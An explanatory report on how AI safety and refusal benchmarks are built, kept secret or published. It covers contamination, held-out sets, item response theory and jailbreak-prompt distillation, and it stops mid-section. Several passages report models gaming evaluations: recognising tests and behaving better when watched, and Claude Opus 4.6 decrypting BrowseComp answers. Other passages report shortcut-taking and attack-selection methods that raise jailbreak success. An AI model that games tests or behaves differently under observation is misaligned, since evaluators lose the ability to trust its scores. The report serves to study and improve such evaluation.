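For the 2024 paper *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built a counterpart to GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote the 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and the team matched them to the originals in difficulty. The team then tested the same models on both sets. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, with the most consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families.

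The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the models that dropped most could solve many of the new problems. Public scores had overstated what some models could do, but the ability was mostly real. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops, so memorisation was probably part of the cause, though the relationship was loose.

A 2025 paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, uses a method that doesn't depend on matching difficulty. They gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, and let the models continue the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases. It did this for none of the questions on a test published after the model. Llama 3.1 8B did it for only 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions, so the missing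 text wasn't just easy to guess.

That result is hard to explain unless the questions were in Qwen's training data. But neither the experiment nor GSM1k can show whether Alibaba put them there deliberately, because a score gap looks the same either way. Only the developer's training records would settle the matter.

Models that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers even if they never saw its questions in training. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that some answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the official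 answers. Encrypting part of a public release may keep it out of training data collected by accident, but it evidently doesn't stop a capable model from finding and decrypting it.

### Refusal tests have no secret answers

Stealing the answers to a refusal benchmark would be pointless, because everyone knows before the test begins which requests a model should decline.

Contamination improves a model's score on a refusal test only if the model learns to treat the listed requests differently from similar ones. A bare list of requests on a website doesn't teach this, but transcripts that pair the requests with refusals might. Accidental contamination probably damages refusal tests less than maths tests, so deliberate tuning is the larger worry.

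There is little direct evidence. As with stripped models, nobody appears to have tested ordinary models' refusals the way GSM1k tested arithmetic. Researchers often compare well-known requests with altered versions, but they usually change more than the wording.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran HarmBench's plain requests on ten models and got harmful responses 18.4% of the time on average. With disguised versions of requests from the same benchmark, the figure rose to as much as 81.8%. This gap doesn't prove that developers taught their models to refuse little beyond HarmBench's exact wording, because the disguised prompts came from methods designed to get past refusals and would probably have worked on models that had never been trained on HarmBench. The smaller gap that Maple and colleagues found between plain and disguised requests is ambiguous for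 the same reason.

### Models that recognise a test

Models often write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Schoen of the evaluation group Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

These remarks are a poor measure of what a model has recognised. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found them in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised tests less often, or it may have mentioned them less often when it did. To deal with this, the UK government's AI Security Institute studies both whether a model can tell tests from real use and how likely it is to do so (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

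Changing the model's internal activity gives better evidence. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion that material was fake, then weakened some of them. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage of its report that appears in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect. The comparison with random patterns matters because tampering with a model could make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Suspicion of a test therefore seems to have improved behaviour in both models, and their ordinary test results probably made them look slightly better behaved than they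 were.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several leading Chinese models, like American ones, notice safety tests and adjust their responses (The Next Web, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from the maker of Kimi K3, scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' awareness had risen from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months.

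Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations from real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks, and each had to decide what to do when it ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

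The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that this was a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real objective or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. So a model's guess about the purpose of a test may matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested.

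A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict part of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into a dishonest shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

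This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the added line mentioned both the benchmark and what it measured. A model told that someone is measuring its behaviour can easily infer the right behaviour. The two experiments also used different tasks, which could equally explain the difference in results.

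Both experiments concern agents, and refusal benchmarks are much simpler. A one-line request for help with a bomb, with no surrounding conversation, looks like a refusal test and little else, so a model that recognises it as a test will nearly always guess what it measures. If Hsu and Arnesen's finding extends to such requests, models should refuse more often in the test than when a real user asks for the same thing, but their experiment doesn't show whether it does.

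Keeping a test secret prevents only one kind of recognition. A model may recognise a well-known request because the list was in its training data, and withholding future lists would prevent that. It may also recognise the style, such as short, context-free requests spread evenly over a company's prohibited subjects, and it could do so even with a list that had never been published.

### Comparing public and held-out requests

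A held-out set consists of test items that a team keeps unpublished so that nobody can train or tune on them. Comparing a model's refusals on public and held-out requests is the simplest way to check for contamination and tuning, but it needs more requests than people might expect.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of 200 public requests and 80% of 200 held-out ones. The difference is 15 points, and its 95% interval is:

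difference ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200)

The part after the ± sign comes to about 6 points, so the interval runs from about 9 to 21. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a gap that large. Here is how the answer changes with fewer requests or a smaller gap:

| Requests in each set | Public refused | Held-out refused | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | about 9 to 21 |
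| 30 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | about −1 to 31 |
| 200 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | about 0 to 10 |

With 30 requests in each set, the same 15-point difference could reflect no effect or a very large one. Even 200 requests in each set are too few to be confident about a 5-point gap. A team would need about 430 in each set for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of that size. A benchmark that holds back a few dozen items can therefore catch heavy tuning but not the modest kind that GSM1k found.

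The calculation rules out chance, but one set may still be harder than the other. A team can largely avoid that problem by writing all 400 requests first, then choosing at random which 200 to publish. Before publication, the two halves should differ only by chance. If models trained afterwards show a clear gap between their scores on the two halves, publication is the likely reason.

The same two sets can reveal tuning by a developer or by someone who strips models, because these push the gap in opposite directions. A developer who tunes to the public list gets more refusals on it than on the held-out list, and someone who removes refusals with the public list gets fewer. The figures below are invented, with 200 requests in each set:

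| Model | Public refused | Held-out refused | Public minus held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released before the list was public | 84% | 82% | +2 points |
| Later model, tuned to the list by its developer | 95% | 80% | +15 points |
| Stripped model, tuned on the list | 2% | 15% | −13 points |

The first gap could easily be due to chance. The interval for the last gap runs from about −18 to −8, so an investigator could conclude with some confidence that the public list had shaped that model.

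A gap of zero is only partly reassuring to a developer, because both scores could still overstate how often the model refuses in ordinary use. A model that recognises both sets as tests might refuse 95% of the requests in each, but only 80% of the same requests from ordinary users.

### How few requests a test needs

If public and held-out tests largely measure the same thing, how much of a test has to be public? *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), from the AI Security Institute and two independent researchers, addresses this question. It applies item response theory, a method examiners developed for tests taken by people, to the results of 192 models on eight public safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items.

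The method gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates abler models from weaker ones. For a harmful request, "ability" usually just means a tendency to refuse. The chance that a model passes an item is:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model with ability 1 passes an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2 half the time. A model with ability 2 passes it about 88% of the time, and a model with ability 0 about 12%. An item gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of passing it. A request that every model refuses doesn't show which model is stricter, however alarming it sounds. At its most informative point, an item with discrimination 2 gives as much information as 16 items with discrimination 0.5, because information is proportional to the square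 of discrimination.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first asked how many separate tendencies the eight benchmarks measure. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks in each group:

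| Factor | Main benchmarks | Notable relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Almost unrelated to refusal strictness |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | The factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65 |

OR-Bench-Hard measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Much of a high score on those two benchmarks therefore reflects a general tendency to refuse.

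The third factor is less convincing than the first. The two benchmarks behind it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two that grade by matching text strings, so the factor may partly reflect the grading method rather than the models' behavior. One of the statistical checks also supported two factors over three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly decide between the two solutions. Only 134 of the 192 models had complete enough results for this part of the analysis.

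The finding most relevant to publication is that a test can be very short. In adaptive testing, a program picks the most informative item for the model being tested, updates its estimate of the model's ability, then picks the next item. About ten items chosen this way estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The resulting model rankings were also close to those from the full tests, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This reduces the work of running those benchmarks by 97–99%.

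Careful selection stops helping quite soon as a test gets longer. At 50 items, random choice recovered the score at least as well for five of the eight benchmarks. Three fixed tests of 25 items each also recovered the three factors fairly well. On refusal strictness, the model ranking from the chosen 25 items had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, compared with 0.90 for a random 25.

A team can show outsiders what its benchmark measures by publishing only a small part of it. It might release 25 of 400 requests as examples and keep the other 375 for scoring. Outsiders couldn't check the hidden requests, but they could still use the sample to rank models roughly.

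A short public test is also easier to tune a model to. A developer can quickly train on 25 requests, and the score then no longer measures how the model responds to other requests. An adaptive test avoids this if it draws on a large private bank, because different models get different questions. But someone has to write and calibrate the whole bank first, so a test that asks each model ten questions still needs far more than ten.

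Small public samples aren't much of an obstacle to safeguard removal either. If ten well-chosen requests can measure how strictly a model refuses, they can also give someone removing its refusals a fair idea of their progress. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are releasing their data and item estimates, so anyone can look up which existing requests are the most informative. Publishing 25 requests instead of 400 protects the test as a measure, but it does little to stop people from using the test to guide refusal removal.

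The correlation of 0.89 also suggests that if a developer's training makes a model stricter in general, its score on a hidden test similar to HarmBench will rise, and that the score will fall if safeguard removal makes the model less strict in general. Someone tuning a model could then get the result they want on a private test in the same style without ever seeing it, so keeping the test private would protect nobody from them. Models with their safeguards removed comply with nearly all unfamiliar questions, which is consistent with this.

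The correlation between the two benchmarks doesn't prove that raising a model's score on one would raise its score on the other, because it comes from comparing different models, not from tuning one model and watching both scores. Training a model on HarmBench's exact requests until it had memorised them would also break the usual relationship. Comparing scores on the public set and a held-out set is therefore still useful. If both rise together, the developer has changed the model's general behaviour, but if only the public score rises, the model has memorised the public requests. Extra caution alone may still raise both scores, so the held-out set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

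Evaluators can also use item response theory to look for tuning one request at a time. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of whether HarmBench measures one ability or several, sorts models by their estimated tendency to refuse, then compares groups of models within each band. If a request measures only the tendency to refuse, equally strict models should refuse it equally often, whichever group they belong to. A team could use the same check to look for public requests that one company's models refuse unusually often compared with equally strict models. The team would have to allow for false alarms, since about 15 of 300 requests would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

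Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a related check to catch models that behave differently when tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on either all or some HarmBench requests, then looked for implausible results, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of runs where the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category. It caught only 35% of runs where the caution applied to every request, because a uniformly cautious model's results look like those of a stricter model.

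Comparing each model with its own earlier score raised the detection rate to at least 94% in every condition. But this comparison helps only if the model behaved normally during the earlier test, which is doubtful for a model that recognises tests in general. The experiment also used models told to be cautious, and a model trained to evade the check might be much harder to catch.

### Tests that can be made again

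Test developers can also deal with stale questions by replacing them regularly. A team that can easily produce a new edition can publish the old one for others to inspect and still have a usable test.

*Jailbreak Distillation* does this with disguised requests. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, started with 200 plain requests from HarmBench. They ran existing attack methods against four small open-weight models to produce a large pool of attack prompts, then kept the 500 that worked on the most models. Every model tested receives the same 500 prompts, which makes results easier to compare than when each attack is customized to the model.

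The prompts worked well on models that had played no part in choosing them:

| Source of prompts | Average success on ten new models |
|---|---|
| HarmBench's plain requests | 18.4% |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing set of disguised requests | 63.2% |
| Best single attack method | 69.9% |
| Random choice from the new pool | 53.1% |
| Prompts that worked on the most development models | 81.8% |

The most important result for renewal is that the ranking of models stayed fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues generated a second edition that excluded every prompt from the first, and compared how the two editions ranked the ten models. The rank correlation was 0.82, meaning the editions ordered 4 of the 45 pairs of models differently. When they instead left one family of models out of constructing the test, the new edition ordered between two and three pairs differently from the original. A new edition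 can therefore replace an old one fairly well, though it might reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

The most effective prompts weren't the best at telling models apart, because every model looks bad when almost everything gets through. The edition with 81.8% success clearly separated 71% of the model pairs, compared with 76% for plain HarmBench. A different rule, which chose the best prompts for each harmful request in turn, lowered success to 73.3% but separated 84% of the pairs. The second rule is probably better for ranking models.

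Renewing a test with new wording also has limits. Both editions started from the same 200 public requests, so a developer who had tuned a model on those subjects would have an advantage in each. As tested, the method covers only English and includes no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A developer can also run the published method, train on the prompts it produces and do better on the next edition, while the model stays open to other attacks.

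Releasing the recipe also creates a security risk. Zhang and colleagues thought the risk was insignificant because the code for every attack method they used was already public, but their results suggest they slightly underestimated it. Choosing the prompts that worked on several models raised the success rate to 81.8%, from 69.9% for the best single method. That gain of about 12 points is meaningful but much smaller than the 81.8% figure alone suggests, and a skilled attacker could think of the same selection step.

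New prompts are least likely to solve the problem of models recognizing tests, since a new attack prompt still looks like an attack. Tests built from real use may do better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents an OpenAI method that starts from recent conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening of each one fixed, and uses it to simulate how a new model would behave after release. The questions are new each time, reflect what people currently ask, and look like ordinary use because they come from it.

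OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, and describes where these approaches fall short. Simulation requires a large store of recent conversations, which a company with millions of users has but a university team usually doesn't. Outsiders can't check the result because the conversations are private. Requests for help with the most serious crimes are rare in ordinary use, so a developer would still need someone to write them.

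## How safety tests are released now and what secrecy costs

Most organisations publish some parts of a safety test and withhold others. How long a part has to stay secret depends on why it was withheld. A team that withholds requests so that developers can't train on them can publish them once it stops using them, but it may have to keep attack prompts from attackers for as long as anyone runs a model vulnerable to them.

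### What each release includes

Some teams still publish their full test sets. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) released all 179 of their test requests, which ask for help with biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. They called the set "a helpful starting point for catastrophic misuse evaluation" and encouraged others to build larger ones.

The ClearHarm team also described the set as big enough for evaluation but not for training. Its small size is weaker protection than it sounds, since one group removed most of a model's refusals with only 100 examples, although those examples included answers and ClearHarm contains only requests. A better defence of publishing the set is that anyone could make a similar one. The team made it by asking an ordinary chat model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to suggest requests that models should refuse.

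Other open benchmarks have different justifications for release. Chao and colleagues cite reproducibility and better defences, while CyberDualEval's ethics statement says misuse is unlikely. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured how much either release helps attackers.

MLCommons, the industry consortium, releases only part of its tests. Its main safety benchmark has a practice set for developers and a held-out official set "to deter overfitting" (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). The consortium's draft jailbreak test used requests from the practice set, covered only open-weight models and reported results anonymously, as MLCommons requires for benchmarks still in development. Maple and colleagues kept the attack prompts private in the finished version.

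A test can also mix public and in-house parts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users apply common adversarial techniques. The score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Because four of the tests are public, outsiders can check much of a model's score without the firm's help, but developers can also tune their models to those tests.

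Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, publishes its results but keeps the questions private "so they stay out of training data". Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and includes 78 reports on individual models. In November 2026, for example, Gray Swan estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Gemini 4 Neon.

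Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 people succeeded at least once. Each of them already knows an attack that worked, so the company's secrecy protects the collection more than the individual prompts.

FAR.AI, the non-profit that released ClearHarm, withheld some of the material behind its ranking of model safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. It presents the ranking and the method but redacts details of successful jailbreaks that might enable misuse. FAR.AI also deliberately held some attacks back, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Withholding this material is consistent with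 releasing ClearHarm, because ClearHarm contains plain requests and the leaderboard depends on working attacks.

Classified testing is the most secretive option. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". That process doesn't measure refusals. A government could test them the same way, but then the public might learn neither the questions nor the scores.

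### The reasons for withholding

Here are the releases for which the organisation's reason is clear:

| Source | What outsiders get | What they don't get | Reason for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | All 179 requests | Nothing withheld | None needed |
| Goel and colleagues | Practice requests | Official requests | Deter overfitting |
| Maple and colleagues | Plain requests, results, broad families of attack | Attack prompts | Partly to avoid helping attackers |
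| Gray Swan | Results | Test items | Keep them out of training data |
| Timm and colleagues | Ranking, method, redacted report | Details of successful jailbreaks | Might enable misuse |

The reason for secrecy depends largely on which part of the benchmark is hidden. Organisations hide attack prompts from attackers and ordinary test questions from developers, whose models might learn them. Their stated reasons for hiding questions don't include slowing down people who remove safety from models.

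Governments also tend to cite contamination, which is test data leaking into training, as a reason for secrecy. NIST started a testing programme in July 2026 that uses data developers can't see in order to prevent this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it isn't a safety test.

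*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its checklist recommends keeping questions or answers private, which can reduce contamination, and inspecting test items by hand where possible. Evaluators can inspect private items only if the test's owner grants access. The guidance doesn't cover refusal testing, so teams that write refusal benchmarks must decide how far it applies to them.

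NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation were only beginning to emerge. The document invited comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026.

Biology is the main exception to the pattern. A detailed question about a virus can itself contain hazardous information, so a team may have to hide it from attackers as well as developers. Some very specific requests about chemistry or explosives could also contain such information, but a request for help with a phishing email hardly would.

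### Errors that outsiders can't find

Publishing a benchmark's requests lets other people find its mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues built ClearHarm partly because they had read earlier benchmarks and disagreed with what they found. One request in StrongREJECT, the set by Souly and colleagues, asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically. Removing the word "hate" turns it into a normal programming question whose answer would be almost as useful to the person who asked. An attack that only rewords such requests can therefore look very effective, even if it would fail on a request that has no innocent version. If StrongREJECT had been private, only its owners could have noticed this problem.

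Published calculations have the same advantage. Yu and colleagues estimated how often Claude 3 Haiku gives unsafe responses, weighting each type of request by its frequency. Requests about violence and extremism make up 0.79% of all queries in their data, yet they estimate that 1.15% of all queries are such requests and get an unsafe response. This is impossible because the second group is part of the first. Their inputs give about 0.15% for violence and 0.9% for sexual content, where they printed 0.12%, so they may have swapped the two results. Readers can find this error in a few minutes with a calculator because the paper includes the inputs.

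Mistakes in a refusal test can also favour the wrong models. Suppose a private test contains 400 supposedly harmful requests, of which 20 are really harmless:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, out of 380 | Harmless requests refused, out of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 380 | 0 | 95% |
| Refuses everything | 380 | 20 | 100% |

The developer of the better model would see that the model had failed 20 requests but couldn't find out why. The developer might then make the model more cautious, which would raise its score but make it worse.

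Outsiders also can't see which subjects a private test leaves out unless its makers tell them. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks state which risks they don't cover. If a test is public, outsiders can read the questions and work out what is missing.

The owner of a private test can also look for errors. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found errors in part of its hidden mathematics test, FrontierMath, during an internal review and updated the questions. But this safeguard depends on the owner's willingness to look for errors and to publish what it finds.

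Test makers can at least report how well their tests work. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successful. They also reported that experts partly disagreed about whether some chemistry and explosives requests were harmful. Readers can't check these figures, but they are much more informative than a score alone.

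*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of business AI systems by employees of the vendor Iterate.ai, ranks eleven other companies' systems, several of them sold by competitors. Unusually, it acknowledges that "a private corpus is unfalsifiable by the reader". Disclosing this is better than hiding it, but a competitor still has no way to contest a low rank.

### Conflicts of interest

Writing good private questions is expensive, and the companies that most want to pay for them are often the ones whose models will be tested. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, but Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced its score. The funding doesn't show that the score was wrong, but because the questions were private, sceptics couldn't rerun them to check the score and could only argue about OpenAI's access.

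In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry mainly about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Their example is Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both companies as customers. They did not see any favouritism in its rankings at the time. But a company in that position has a reason to write questions that suit its clients, and nobody outside can tell whether it has done so.

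Bansal and Maini also tested whether bias could arise if everyone acted in good faith. They used two language models with similar ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as stand-ins for the staff of two rival data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the answers were used to train a separate copy of a smaller model from the French company Mistral. GPT-4o and Claude then judged which copy gave the better answers to 805 new questions:

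| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Replacing one judge with the other changed the first copy's rating by 44 points on a popular leaderboard's scale, where people treat gaps of 5 to 20 points as important.

Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but the data don't support separate estimates because both calculations use the same difference of 93 votes between the judges. If the two copies were equally good, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude favoured the copy trained on its own answers by about 11 points. If that copy deserved 55% of the votes, each judge favoured its own copy by about 6 points. Telling these possibilities apart would require a third, unrelated judge. The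 experiment does show that the choice of judge can change the result even when nobody cheats.

Refusal tests are probably less open to grader bias than tests of which answer is better, because a grader can follow a written rule about what counts as harmful help. Bias could still affect the grading of answers that comply but add a warning. A company that trains a client's model to answer sensitive questions this way may honestly believe such answers are safe and grade them leniently.

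Gray Swan has a similar mix of roles. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers leading developers findings they can cite when they release a model, and the company's tracker ranks those developers' models. The company has an independence policy and invites people to report errors. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also make AI models. Because of these ties, both companies' private test questions need more outside checking than a university's would. The ties are not evidence of bias, and people with the necessary expertise are likely to have worked with the industry.

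Bansal and Maini propose that private evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to developers, and that different organisations handle training and evaluation. Publishing the ties takes almost no effort and should be routine. Full separation would be harder, because evaluators may fund their public rankings by selling data or testing services to developers.

### Developers with many attempts

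Large developers can also gain from a private test by taking it more often. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The questions are always new, so developers can't memorise them. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers could submit several versions of a model during anonymous testing and keep the best result, which tended to favour large companies with closed models.

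The same could happen with a hidden refusal test. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each would refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run. On a hidden test of 200 requests, each version's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 2.1 points

If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 93%, while a small developer that submits one version can expect 90%. The larger developer gains three points without seeing the questions or making its model safer. Test owners can prevent most of this advantage by limiting the number of attempts and publishing every result.

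### Who loses access

Judging by their past practice, companies that release leading models would lose little if public safety tests disappeared. Röttger and colleagues found that the publications for 29 leading models up to July 2024 used only 14 open safety datasets, six of which appeared only once. The most popular was TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods and isn't a refusal test. For Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3, the companies reported safety results only from their own undisclosed data.

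The review continued until December 2024, and some of its 144 datasets didn't exist when the models came out. It would therefore be a little unfair to compare that total with the 14 datasets and conclude that companies ignored nine tenths of them. Companies may also use more public tests now.

Other researchers would lose much more. Of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones. If the older datasets had been private, those 34 would have needed different material or an agreement with the owner. Some might have been better as a result, since copying a list also copies its mistakes and makes contamination more likely. But a graduate student with a new idea about refusals usually doesn't have the time or money to write and check several hundred requests before testing it.

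Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 datasets were only in English. Anyone can translate a public test into Swahili or Korean and check whether a model still refuses, but if the test is private, speakers of those languages have to wait for the owner to translate it.

A small developer needs to test its model repeatedly during training. It can run a public test every night for the price of the computing. A private test may require an application, a fee or a wait, and may return only a total score. Practice sets like the one from MLCommons solve much of this problem if they resemble the hidden set closely enough that progress on one carries over to the other.

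Tech Against Terrorism has called for specialists in each kind of harm to build and publish safety tests, so that people can compare models, criticise methods and credit careful developers. Comparing models and crediting developers requires only published scores, but criticising the methods also requires the grading rules and at least some of the questions. The proposal therefore doesn't require publishing every attack prompt, or even every plain request.

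### Ways to check a private test

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists data contamination and opaque dataset curation among the faults of current AI testing. Secrecy reduces contamination but makes curation more opaque. Several arrangements can restore part of what outsiders lose to secrecy.

**Outside audit.** The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence. An auditor of a private test could read some of its questions and regrade some of the responses. In the earlier example, where 20 of 400 requests were mislabelled, an auditor who checked 25 at random would have about a 73% chance of finding at least one mislabelled request, and checking 60 would raise that to about 96%. It matters who pays the auditor and who chooses the sample. The auditor has to choose it, because the test's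 owner could leave out the doubtful items.

**Vetted access.** Timm and colleagues offer their unredacted report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, who must give their name, organisation and intended use. This lets experts check the work without making working attacks public, but requiring researchers to be "established" could exclude a student or a small developer. FAR.AI also sent the full version to leading companies before publication so that they could correct facts and improve their security. The next edition will therefore need new attacks.

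**Sample items.** A test's owner can publish a few questions to show what the rest are like. About ten well-chosen requests are enough to estimate some refusal scores fairly well, so outsiders can learn a lot about what a test measures from even a small sample. They learn much less about errors in the unpublished questions.

**Retirement.** When a team replaces its questions, it can publish the old ones along with each model's responses. Outsiders can then check past scores, though too late to help anyone who relied on them. If the team also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file at the start (a short code that changes if a single character does), it can later prove that it hasn't altered the questions. Retirement works well for plain requests but badly for attack prompts, because old copies of open-weight models will still be vulnerable to them.

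**Tiered reporting.** The most detailed scheme comes from Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which sorts information about biological tests by who may see it:

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | General methods, main findings, limitations, one sample question with hazardous details removed |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, other developers and selected researchers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and analysis |
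| Only those who need it to act | Specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets, training data |

By default, the scheme allows information to be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't add to the danger. Details of a weakness can go to more people once the developer has fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

The scheme can also bias the public record, because publication can depend on the result. The Forum advises against publishing a finding that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if the finding could significantly increase biological risks. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models, finds such a weakness in three and publishes only the other seven reports. All the public reports are then clean, although three of the ten models have a weakness. The evaluator could correct this by announcing that it had withheld three results, without naming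 the models, but the Forum places even anonymous findings of this kind in the middle tier, which is for trusted networks.

By contrast, FAR.AI named Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the weakest of the four models in its July ranking. It estimated that finding a jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can learn from this where to start, but customers also gain a reason to complain and developers a reason to act. Naming the models seems justified, because all four are closed models whose developers can add defences at once, and FAR.AI withheld the attacks. The Forum's caution about naming models deserves some scepticism, since its members are AI developers who would rather not see their own models at the bottom of such a list.

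Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. That argument doesn't extend to refusal tests, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to, and the details of the test could help someone get the explanation.

### Keeping a private test private

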